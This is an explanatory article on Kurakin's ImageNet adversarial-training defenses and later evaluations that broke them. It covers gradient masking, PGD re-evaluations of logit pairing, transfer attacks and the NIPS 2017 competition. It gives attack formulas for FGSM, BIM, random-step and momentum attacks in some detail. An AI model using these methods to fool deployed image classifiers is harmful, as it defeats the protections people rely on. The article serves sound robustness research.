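# How Alexey Kurakin's ImageNet adversarial defenses fared under later evaluations

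## What Kurakin's team built and what it claimed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In image recognition, the change can be too faint for a person to notice, so a classifier may mislabel a picture that still clearly shows a washing machine. Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, working in separate teams, showed in 2013 how to produce such inputs using a model's gradients, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025).

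Between 2016 and 2018, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, many of them at the research group Google Brain, made the first attempts to train classifiers that resist adversarial examples on ImageNet, the standard large benchmark for image classification. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2017) reported the central experiment. The classifier they trained is called "the 2016 model" because a preprint came out in November 2016. Kurakin then worked on two more defenses and on measuring how well adversarial examples made for one model fool another, and how well they work when seen through a camera. Stronger attacks later defeated most of the defenses, but some of the measurements still hold.

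### Images, budgets and attackers

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version of ImageNet used in this work, which has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, each with one label out of 1,000. Models are usually scored by top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class the model ranks first. Many of the classes are similar, and 120 of them are dog breeds, so an attacker who wants any wrong answer can often get one easily by making the model mistake one breed for another.

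The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change on a scale of 0 to 255. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept their main experiments to budgets of 16 or less, reasoning that people see such a change as slight noise, if they see it at all. Most of the later results also use ε = 16, about 6% of the range. The budget makes defenses comparable, but Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) acknowledge in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that real attackers would probably use changes that no such bound describes well.

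The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute its gradients directly. NIST says the main reason to assume this much knowledge is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the model. In the Kurakin team's work, such an attacker usually makes adversarial examples on a different model and relies on transfer, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another.

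### The attack formulas

All the attacks use the model's loss J(x, y), which for these classifiers equals −log p(y | x). The loss rises as the probability that the model assigns to class y for image x falls. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on the correct class, while an attacker changes only the image.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. With y as the correct class:

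x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓ J shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. FGSM uses only that sign and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. It is a single-step attack because it computes the gradient once and changes the image once.

The argument behind it starts from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum w · x. Adding a perturbation η changes the output by w · η. If η = ε · sign(w), no term of that sum is negative, and the total change is ε·m·n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average absolute value of the weights. No input value changes by more than ε, but the change in the output grows with n. Inception v3, the Google classifier on which Kurakin's team did most of its work, takes 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or about 268,000 numbers.

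FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget for a linear classifier, but for a deep network it does so only to the extent that the loss is nearly linear over a distance of ε. If the loss curves sharply close to the image, FGSM can miss adversarial examples that still exist nearby, which researchers call gradient masking.

Kurakin's team preferred a variant for training, Step-LL. It takes the class ℓ to which the model gives the lowest probability and moves the image towards it:

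x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, ℓ)), where ℓ = argmin p(y | x)

The minus sign means the attack lowers the loss for ℓ instead of raising the loss for the correct class. In a well-trained classifier, the least likely class is usually very different from the correct one, so a successful attack produces a gross mistake, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane, rather than confusing two breeds of sled dog.

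Iterative attacks take many small steps and compute a new gradient at each, so they can follow a loss that bends. The photograph study introduced the basic iterative method (BIM):

x₀ = x, xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y)))

Clip(x′) = min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}

Clipping after every step keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and within the legal range. Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps at ε = 16. The iterative least-likely-class attack uses the same procedure but targets ℓ and subtracts each step instead of adding it.

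These attacks differ greatly in strength. On 1,000 images at ε = 16, an ordinary Inception v3 was about 35% accurate against FGSM, 22% against BIM and close to zero against the iterative least-likely-class attack.

### Training the 2016 model

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Goodfellow and colleagues had made it practical on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits in ten classes. Their training loss gave equal weight to clean images and to FGSM versions of them. Accuracy on FGSM examples rose from 10.6% to 82.1%, with pixel changes of up to 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 64 on a scale of 0 to 255. Networks trained with random noise of the same size stayed below 14%. It was still unclear whether the method would work with a thousand classes and a far larger network.

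Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to Inception v3. Each training step starts with a batch of 32 images. For 16 of them, the procedure uses the current network to find the least likely class, computes one gradient and applies Step-LL. The altered images replace the originals but keep the correct labels, and the other 16 images stay clean. The procedure then updates the network's weights on the mixed batch, and the next step generates new adversarial examples from the updated weights.

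The procedure picks ε at random for each altered image, up to a maximum of 16, because the researchers had found that a network trained with one fixed ε became resistant only at that value.

Adversarial images also count for less than clean ones. If the first sum runs over the 16 clean images and the second over the 16 altered ones, the loss for a batch is:

[Σ J(xᵢ, yᵢ) + 0.3 · Σ J(xᵢ′, yᵢ)] / (16 + 0.3 · 16)

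The adversarial half of each batch thus carries about 23% of the weight. Both the reduced weight and the even split protect accuracy on clean images. When the team varied the split, four adversarial images per batch gave 65.8% accuracy on Step-LL examples at ε = 16 and 78.3% on clean images. With sixteen, the figures were 75.4% and 77.6%. Replacing the whole batch raised accuracy against the attack only to 75.8% and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points.

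The team also based its choice of Step-LL on a comparison of training methods. After 90,000 updates, networks trained on Step-LL examples reached 72.2% accuracy against FGSM at ε = 16, and networks trained on steps towards a random class reached 72.5%, compared with 36.7% for an undefended network. Training on random noise left accuracy at 32% to 33%, slightly worse than no defense. Networks trained on FGSM examples scored higher than any of these, but only because FGSM's perturbations revealed the correct label, an effect the team named label leaking.

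Single-step attacks also require less computation. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so generating adversarial images with a 20-step attack takes about twenty times as much work during training. The team also tried training on iterative examples, but according to Kannan and colleagues, this did not produce general robustness either.

### The result and its stated limit

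The 2016 model did very well against the kind of attack it had trained on. At ε = 16, the defense raised accuracy on Step-LL examples from 29.5% to 73.9%, which seemed to recover most of the accuracy lost to the attack. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%.

Iterative attacks undid nearly all of this. Against the iterative least-likely-class attack at ε = 16 the 2016 model kept 1.5%, where the undefended network kept 0.7%. In other words, the defense saved about eight more images in every thousand. Another training run from the same paper, with a clean accuracy of 77.5%, shows how accuracy changed with the budget:

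| White-box attack on the adversarially trained network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 74.6% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 23.2% | 21.5% | 21.0% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 30.2% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

Even at ε = 2, a change of less than 1% of the pixel range, both iterative attacks cut the network's accuracy to about 30%. Its 21.0% accuracy against BIM at ε = 16 is no better than the 22% for an undefended Inception v3 in the separate test on 1,000 images.

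The team printed the iterative results beside the single-step ones and conceded in the paper's conclusion that adversarial training "didn't help much against iterative methods". Anyone who later broke the 2016 model with an iterative white-box attack was therefore confirming a published finding. The abstract is accurate but less plain. It claims robustness only to single-step attacks, so readers have to infer the failure against the rest. Later papers that Kurakin co-wrote state the weakness outright, and Kannan and colleagues list the 1.5% and the 0.7% in their results table.

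The paper's more ambitious claim was that the 2016 model had indirect protection against black-box attackers, who lack access to its weights. Kurakin's team had found that iterative examples transfer between models less often than single-step ones, and reasoned that a black-box attacker would therefore do best with a single-step attack, which the model resisted. But the team had shown only that the model resisted single-step examples computed from its own gradients, whereas a black-box attacker computes them from another model's. The transfer measurements behind the argument were also all between undefended models.

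### The later work and the claims to test

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues tried to close that gap by also training on adversarial examples made on other, fixed models, whose gradients the network being trained cannot influence. Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a training penalty that pulls together the network's raw outputs, or logits, for a clean image and its adversarial version. In the photograph study, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the cropped pictures through Inception v3.

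Four claims from this work were specific enough for others to test. One is that the 2016 model's resistance to single-step attacks is real, meaning that it reached 73.9% accuracy at ε = 16 because few adversarial examples exist one step away, not because FGSM and related attacks failed to find them. Another is that the model also resists black-box attacks, which anyone could test by generating adversarial examples on an undefended network and running the defended one on them.

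The claim for ALP was bolder because it covered white-box iterative attacks, which had defeated the 2016 model. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy at ε = 16 in tests that included projected gradient descent (PGD), here BIM from a random starting point within the budget. They ran their iterative attacks for at most ten steps, so the figure would hold against longer attacks only if extra steps did not make them more effective.

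The fourth claim was that many adversarial images still fool a classifier after printing and photographing degrade them, even though nobody designed them to survive this. The claim did not depend on any defense working.

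## Attacks with full access to the defended models

The 2016 model was 73.9% accurate under Step-LL at ε = 16. Tramèr and colleagues retested it and found that much of this apparent resistance arose because Step-LL had become worse at finding adversarial examples one step away, not because there were few to find.

### How single-step training can fail

Adversarial training aims to find network weights θ that keep the loss low even on the worst image within the budget:

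min over θ of the average of [ max J(x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Kurakin's team used the output of Step-LL in its place. A flexible enough network can then reach a low training loss in two very different ways. It can classify every image within the budget correctly, which is the goal. Or its loss can curve so sharply around each image that the single gradient leads somewhere harmless:

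J(x′ from the single step, y) ≪ max J(x′, y)

Tramèr and colleagues call this outcome a degenerate minimum. Training can reach it because the network's weights determine both how it classifies the attacked image and, through the gradient, the attacked image itself. The training loss does not penalize weak attacks. They compare the result to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designer wanted.

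This differs from memorizing the perturbations seen in training, because a network that had only done that could still produce strong attacks on other networks. The 2016 model produces weaker attacks than an ordinary Inception v3 does. At ε = 16/256, an undefended Inception v4 is 68.9% accurate on Step-LL examples made with the 2016 model and 60.8% accurate on those made with the ordinary Inception v3.

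### An example with one pixel

An invented case makes the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose a classifier with two classes looks at a single pixel, and an attacker may shift the pixel's value by up to 16. The loss on the correct class depends on the shift as follows, with straight lines between the points:

| Shift | −16 | −8 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +8 | +16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 2.90 |

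With two classes, the classifier is wrong once the loss exceeds about 0.69, where the correct class has a probability of one half. Every shift of +5 or more is therefore an adversarial example.

FGSM uses only the slope at zero. There the loss falls as the pixel value rises, so FGSM moves the pixel the full 16 units down, where the loss is 0.16, even lower than at the start. Training on this attack would appear almost completely successful, although the highest loss within the budget is 2.90.

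Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for this situation. It first moves each pixel value by α in a random direction, then spends the rest of the budget on one gradient step from the new point:

x′ = x + α · sign(r), with r drawn from a normal distribution

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y))

With α = 8, the pixel lands on +8 or −8 with equal probability. The attack succeeds from +8, where the slope points up towards +16, but fails from −8, where the slope points back to zero. An attacker can try again if it fails. Two gradient steps of 8 units without the random start would fail every time, since they lead from 0 to −8 and back to 0.

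### The evidence on the 2016 model

Tramèr and colleagues ran the least-likely-class version of this attack on 10,000 random test images, with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2. They repeated the experiment on Inception ResNet v2, a larger Google classifier they had trained with the same procedure.

| Accuracy at ε = 16/256 | Step-LL | Random step, then Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 30.4% | 20.0% | 13.7% |
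| The 2016 model | 73.4% | 35.2% | 41.7% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 49.3% | 43.7% | 30.1% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 78.6% | 62.5% | 58.4% |

The random step lowers the undefended Inception v3's accuracy by about 10 points and the 2016 model's by 38, although the attack still computes only one gradient. It does more damage to the 2016 model than two gradient steps do, so the gradient at the original image is a worse guide than a random direction. The 73.9% therefore did not reflect a scarcity of adversarial examples one step away. The 2016 model still has some resistance, since its 35.2% accuracy is well above the undefended network's 20.0%. The larger network kept more of its accuracy, and two gradient steps were the stronger attack on it, so the same training procedure distorts some networks more than others.

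Other measurements support the diagnosis. Tramèr and colleagues compared the directions of single-step and iterative perturbations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.13 for the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the 2016 model. Two random perturbations of an image with 268,000 values would typically have a similarity within a few thousandths of zero, so 0.13 is well above chance. Step-LL also reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on the 2016 model, compared with 19% on the ordinary one.

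The 2016 model's gradients were steep but pointed the wrong way for an attacker. They averaged 0.17, against 0.10 for the ordinary network, so the figures above were not due to a nearly flat loss around each image, which would have given an attacker little gradient to follow.

The researchers also searched 500 correctly classified images for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations per image that each partly followed the gradient and fooled the network. On the 2016 model, at budgets of 10 and above, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the rest. A network with real resistance would have few images with that many.

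Ensemble adversarial training, which also uses examples made on other networks, reduced the gradient masking. Step-LL reached 13% and 18% of the attainable loss on two Inception v3 models, up from 7%, and an attack with two gradient steps was again stronger than one with a random step and one gradient step. But iterative and random-step white-box attacks still made these models about as inaccurate as the 2016 model. The better gradients made the models easier to evaluate but did not make them robust to an attacker who had the weights.

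### What the obfuscated-gradients paper tested

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made gradient masking widely known with *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, but they did not test Kurakin's defenses. They examined nine defenses from papers at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly, each under the conditions set in its original paper. They left out ensemble adversarial training because its paper claimed only black-box security.

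The term "obfuscated gradients" doesn't quite fit the 2016 model either. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reserves it for defenses whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable, for instance because part of the computation has no gradient or changes at random. The paper distinguishes these from networks that acquire misleading gradients during training, for which it cites Tramèr and colleagues. It cites Kurakin's 2016 work as evidence that adversarial training is difficult on ImageNet.

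Their list of five warning signs is still useful here, and the 2016 model gives a mixed result:

- **Single-step attacks beat iterative ones.** The 2016 model shows this only in the narrow comparison between a random step plus one gradient and two gradient steps. With 20 steps, the iterative attack won easily.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** This holds for single-step attacks, since Step-LL examples from other networks did more damage than the model's own.
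- **Unlimited attacks fail on some images.** There is little sign of this, because the iterative least-likely-class attack already succeeded on almost every image at ε = 16.
- **Random sampling finds examples that gradients miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more samples per image. The random-step result points in this direction but is not the same test.
- **A larger budget does not help the attacker.** Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured 73.5% under Step-LL at ε = 2 and 73.9% at ε = 16. Their undefended network was nearly as flat, though, at 30.8% and 29.5%, so this sign alone says little about the defense.

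The clear signs all involve attacks that compute one or two gradients. Kurakin's team had already published longer attacks, and these exposed the weakness without a checklist.

Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed one of the broken defenses, which resizes each image to a random size and pads it with a random border before classification. In the NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial examples, Xie's team put this step in front of a model that Tramèr and Kurakin's group had trained. The strongest attack in Xie and colleagues' original paper left an ordinary Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. They considered an attack over many more random patterns computationally impossible.

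Athalye and colleagues showed that the attacker does not need to cover all the patterns. At each step their attack samples some random transformations t, computes the gradient through each and follows the average, because

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

This reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at ε = 0.031 on a 0 to 1 scale (about 8 on a 0 to 255 scale). They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten random runs. They tested the randomization in front of an undefended network, so the result does not show how accurate the competition entry would be under this attack.

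### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues' defense, ALP, adds a penalty to the loss of ordinary adversarial training:

loss = (average J over clean and adversarial images) + λ · (average of D(z(x), z(x′)))

Here z(x) is the network's logits, D measures the distance between two sets of logits, and λ is the penalty's weight. Suppose the logits for a clean picture of a cat are 9 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and an attack changes them to 6 and 5. The network still classifies the picture correctly, but if D is the sum of squared differences, the penalty is 3² + 3² = 18. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow reasoned that adversarial training only trains a network to label the altered picture "cat", while pairing also trains it to treat that picture as similar to the clean original.

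The logit-pairing penalty can shrink because the model has become more robust or because the attack used in training has become worse at moving the logits. Tramèr and colleagues had already found the second problem in single-step adversarial training. Distinguishing between the two explanations required a stronger attack than the ten-step attacks used to measure the reported 27.9% accuracy at ε = 16/255.

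In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran a stronger attack using the code and a trained model that Kannan and colleagues had published. Accuracy fell sharply when they raised the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it until it stopped improving or reached 1,000 steps. At ε = 16/255, accuracy was 0.6% when the attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, and the model predicted that class for 98.6% of images. Accuracy was 0.1% when the attack could cause any wrong answer.

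Plots showed that the loss surface near some images was bumpier with ALP than on an undefended network. PGD needed more steps on this surface but still succeeded. ALP therefore slowed the attack, which gives little protection against an attacker who can run it for longer.

In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models. The objection has some force. According to the code page for *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, the broken model was a ResNet-v2-50 that classified ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. The 27.9% came from an Inception v3, so the two numbers are not results for the same network. But nobody outside the team could check the unreleased models, and a ten-step test was weak evidence of their robustness too.

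In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also objected that the model broken in the re-evaluation was trained to classify only clean images, with adversarial images entering through the penalty. Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended combining ALP with adversarial training on batches half clean and half adversarial.

Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the dataset, and also tested another ALP model that Kannan's team had released. Their strongest attack took 400 PGD steps from each of 100 random starting points. The table gives accuracy at ε = 16 on 1,000 images, with a random wrong class as the target:

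| Training | Clean images | 10 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Clean images with ALP | 53.5% | 17.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| ALP model released by Kannan's team | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial with ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
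| All adversarial | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| All adversarial with ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model looks like the most robust of the seven against a ten-step attack, but it falls far behind plain adversarial training against the strongest attack. Kannan's team had first trained their model on the full ImageNet, an advantage in this comparison that makes its final 3.6% look worse.

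Adding ALP to half-adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 4.1 points. Adding it to fully adversarial training raised that accuracy by only 0.2 points, or two images in the thousand, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.2 points. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, ALP without further adversarial training kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack at ε = 16, compared with 7.3% for half-adversarial training without ALP. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that ALP may provide some robustness, though far less than its inventors had reported, but could not rule out that even this gain came from a distorted loss.

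Two other methods from the same paper, which need less computation and use no adversarial images, fared worse under these attacks. Clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of different clean images, and logit squeezing keeps all logits small. On Tiny ImageNet at ε = 16, they scored 12.2% and 12.8% under the ten-step attack, and less than 1% each under the strongest attack.

### After the re-evaluations

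Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that they were investigating the unreleased models. They do not seem to have published any results from that investigation, or a correction or withdrawal of the 27.9% figure. In December 2018, the abstract of *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* still gave 27.9% as the accuracy of prior art under ten-step PGD. The abstract included a 2,000-step result for the new method but none for ALP.

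Kurakin and Goodfellow, two of the three researchers behind ALP, soon endorsed stricter rules for testing defenses. They joined several critics in writing *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which cites both re-evaluations of ALP among the work showing that most proposed defenses had incorrect or incomplete evaluations. The guide recommends reporting a defense's accuracy under the strongest known attack, and calls a higher original result "wrong" if later work has overturned it.

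Following much of this advice would have exposed the problems described above. The guide warns against relying on FGSM alone and against testing a defense only with the attack used to train it. It recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack still improves, and trying at least ten random starting points. According to the guide, white-box attacks on ImageNet at ε = 8/255 with a step size of 1 will probably need up to 100 or 1,000 steps. It adds that there is little reason to assume an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000. It also recommends that researchers release the exact model they evaluated, which would have settled the dispute over ALP.

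Carlini and colleagues stress that a defense could pass every item on their checklist and still be worthless. They consider the most important test to be an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defense to target its particular weak point. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) goes further and argues that such attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own tuning. For example, averaging gradients over random transformations defeated Xie's defense but would not help against the released ALP models, which have no randomness. Attacking those models took more steps and, for some images, a luckier starting point.

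## Whether attacks carry over to other models and to photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured how often adversarial examples transferred between two undefended Inception v3 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. At ε = 16, 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled one network also fooled the other. The rate was 46% for BIM and 13% for the iterative least-likely-class attack.

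The attacks that were most effective against their source network transferred least to other models. The team suggested that iterative attacks fit one network's weights too closely, but did not investigate further. They inferred from this ranking that the 2016 model had indirect protection against black-box attackers.

### What the transfer rates measured

These rates count only images that the source network classified correctly when clean and incorrectly after the attack. They are relevant to an attacker who can test each example on the source network and discard the failures. But BIM fools the source network on more images than FGSM does, so its 46% is a share of a larger number. Out of 100 images, FGSM turned roughly 43 from right to wrong on the source network, and BIM roughly 56. At transfer rates of 56% for FGSM and 46% for BIM, about 24 and 26 of the original 100 images transferred,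 which is almost the same number.

The team's appendix confirms this. When they sent every image to the second network without filtering, its accuracy was 48% under FGSM, 49% under BIM and 68% under the iterative least-likely-class attack. Only the last attack transferred badly in absolute terms.

All the networks in the experiment also belonged to the Inception family. Even moving from Inception v3 to v4 lowered the transfer rates to 47%, 33% and 9%. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) write in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* that attacks transfer best between similar models and often fail between convolutional networks, such as Inception, and vision transformers, a newer design.

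### Black-box attacks on the 2016 model

Tramèr, Kurakin and their co-authors tested the 2016 model on Step-LL examples made on an undefended Inception v4. At ε = 16/256, these examples cut the model's accuracy to 63.7%, compared with 73.4% when the attacker used the model's own gradients. This attack was weaker when the attacker knew the model's weights because of gradient masking.

Their remedy was ensemble adversarial training. For each batch, it randomly picks either the network being trained or one of several fixed networks, computes Step-LL examples on that network, and replaces half the batch's images with them.

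Tramèr and colleagues then ran 20 transferred attacks, made on networks that had played no part in training, and recorded the lowest accuracy that any of them caused. All figures are for ε = 16/256:

| Model | Clean images | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| The 2016 model | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3, ensemble training with two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
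| Inception v3, ensemble training with three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Under black-box attack, the 2016 model was about 10 points more accurate than an undefended network, compared with 43 points in the white-box Step-LL test. Ensemble training added another 7 points but slightly reduced clean accuracy. Adding a third fixed network barely improved accuracy against transferred attacks. It also meant the model trained on fewer adversarial examples generated from itself, which probably explains why its white-box accuracy fell to 56.7%.

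The strongest attacks in this test were versions of FGSM. Iterative attacks transferred poorly, as they had in 2016, and combining the three held-out networks into one source did not help. The good results for ensemble training therefore depended on the poor transfer of iterative attacks, as the earlier inference had. Tramèr and colleagues proved a limited guarantee, but it covers only future attackers who are not "much stronger", on average, than the fixed networks used in training.

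### The NIPS 2017 competition

A public contest soon brought in stronger attackers. Kurakin was its lead organiser, according to *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), the proposal for a later competition. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues explain that they wanted a contest because researchers who test their own defense may miss an attack that an independent team with an incentive to win would find.

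Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defense. An attack program could not query the defenses. It had 500 seconds to alter each batch of 100 images, and the organisers randomly set the maximum change to each pixel value at 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255. The final round used 5,000 photographs that no team had seen, and included 156 attacks and 107 defenses. A defense's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks that ran successfully.

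The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 placed first among 70 entries in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The organisers had chosen easy images, on which the model was 97.9% accurate without any attack. Its score is therefore not comparable with the 73.0% above, which was measured on ordinary ImageNet images under the most damaging attack.

Tramèr's group then released the model, and many teams built their final entries on it. After the contest the organisers also computed each defense's accuracy against the one attack that hurt it most:

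| Defense in the final round | Rank | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network, from a team at Tsinghua University | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, from Xie's team | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random changes to the image, from Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble-trained model without additions | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning entry used a separate network to estimate the perturbation and subtract it before classification. Under one attack, it classified only about one image in eight correctly, well below its average. Average scores overstated the robustness of every defense because the pool contained many weak attacks, including 65 that tried to force a specific wrong class and rarely succeeded. No defense had a worst-case accuracy above 53.6%.

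The 1.9% figure does not measure transfer, because once the model was public, contestants could compute its gradients and attack it directly. Moraes's entry put a layer of random changes in front of the same released model, and attacks aimed at the model itself still left that entry with 53.6%. Nobody in the contest could adapt an attack to the layer through repeated queries, so an attacker who could might have done better.

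### How iterative attacks learned to transfer

The Tsinghua team also won both attack tracks, with a small change to BIM. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running sum of past gradients and step in the direction of that sum:

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇J(xₙ, y) / ‖∇J(xₙ, y)‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁)

Dividing by ‖∇J‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives each step equal weight in the running sum. With μ = 0 the method is the same as BIM, and with μ = 1, the value that worked best, it adds up all the gradients so far. A plain iterative attack can end up in a small region of images that only the source network misclassifies. The running sum changes direction more slowly, so an irregularity in the loss at one point has less effect on the final image.

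The team likened an attack to training. An adversarial example "trained" on one network may overfit to it, and the usual cures for overfitting, steadier optimization and more data, should help. More data here means more source networks, whose logits the attack averages. The following accuracies are for ε = 16, on 1,000 images that every network classified correctly before the attack:

| Source of the attack | Target | FGSM | BIM | With momentum |
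|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 71.8% | 77.2% | 51.2% |
| Three other undefended networks | Inception v3 | 54.3% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Six other networks | Inception v3, ensemble training with three fixed networks | 85.0% | 81.3% | 59.7% |
| Six other networks | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training | 93.6% | 90.1% | 76.7% |

The top row repeats the 2016 finding that plain BIM transfers worse than FGSM when the attack uses one source network. Three source networks are enough to reverse this ranking, even without momentum. The ranking therefore applied only to plain attacks computed on a single ordinary network, and attackers had no reason to limit themselves to those. The winning entry for attacks that could cause any wrong answer even used the 2016 model as one of its eight source networks, though with a quarter of the weight of each of the others.

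Ensemble training still clearly helped. Momentum examples made on a single undefended network left the ensemble-trained networks with 74% to 92% accuracy, depending on the source and the target. Attacks built on six combined networks lowered this to 60% to 77%. Two of the six had undergone ensemble training, which may be why combining networks helped Dong and colleagues but not Tramèr's group, which used three undefended ones.

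In Kurakin's next paper, Kannan and colleagues lowered the ensemble-trained Inception v3's black-box accuracy further, from 66.6% to 47.1% at a maximum budget of 16/255. They computed the adversarial examples on a network trained with ALP, which itself failed as a white-box defense. The attack was an ordinary iterative one that aimed at a random class, without momentum, so here too the choice of source network mattered more than the number of steps.

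Kannan and colleagues proposed that the source model's training on multi-step attacks was responsible, since all earlier transfer tests had used source models trained on attacks of at most two steps, but they had not isolated that cause. Their ALP model scored 46.7% against the strongest black-box attack tested on it, which matched the weakened ensemble model.

Other groups changed how an attack computes its gradient. One method applies a random transformation, such as resizing, to the image before each step, so that the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. Another gives more weight to the gradient that flows through a residual network's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer.

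In April 2020 Tramèr and colleagues added a correction to their paper. The best attack they knew of, the skip-connection method of Wu and colleagues, reduced their most robust ImageNet model to 22% accuracy at ε = 16/255. The lowest accuracy they had originally reported for that model was 73.0%. They said that ensemble adversarial training still improves robustness to these attacks, which is consistent with Dong's results, but they no longer presented it as the best available defense. The 2016 model was less robust than the ensemble-trained versions in the original transfer tests, and nothing suggests that it would be more robust to the newer attacks.

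### Transfer attacks against newer defenses

Recent studies of other models report results less favourable to attackers. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran ten transfer attacks, including ones based on momentum, input variation and skip connections, on a ResNet-50 trained with PGD examples. At ε = 4/255, each attack left at least 97% of the network's predictions unchanged, whereas the strongest changed about 90% of an undefended ResNet-50's predictions. This ε is a quarter of the one in Kurakin's tests, so the 97% can't be compared with the 22%. The difference between the two ResNets does show how much choosing undefended targets raises the success rates reported in attack papers.

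The benchmark also bears on Kannan's explanation. Attacks on well-defended targets worked better when the source model was itself robust. One method changed 0.5% of a large defended transformer's predictions with an undefended source and 8.2% with a robust one. Against an undefended target, robust sources made attacks less successful, by 35 percentage points on average. An attacker does best with a source trained similarly to the target, so a group that publishes a strong defense also gives attackers a better source to use against other defended models.

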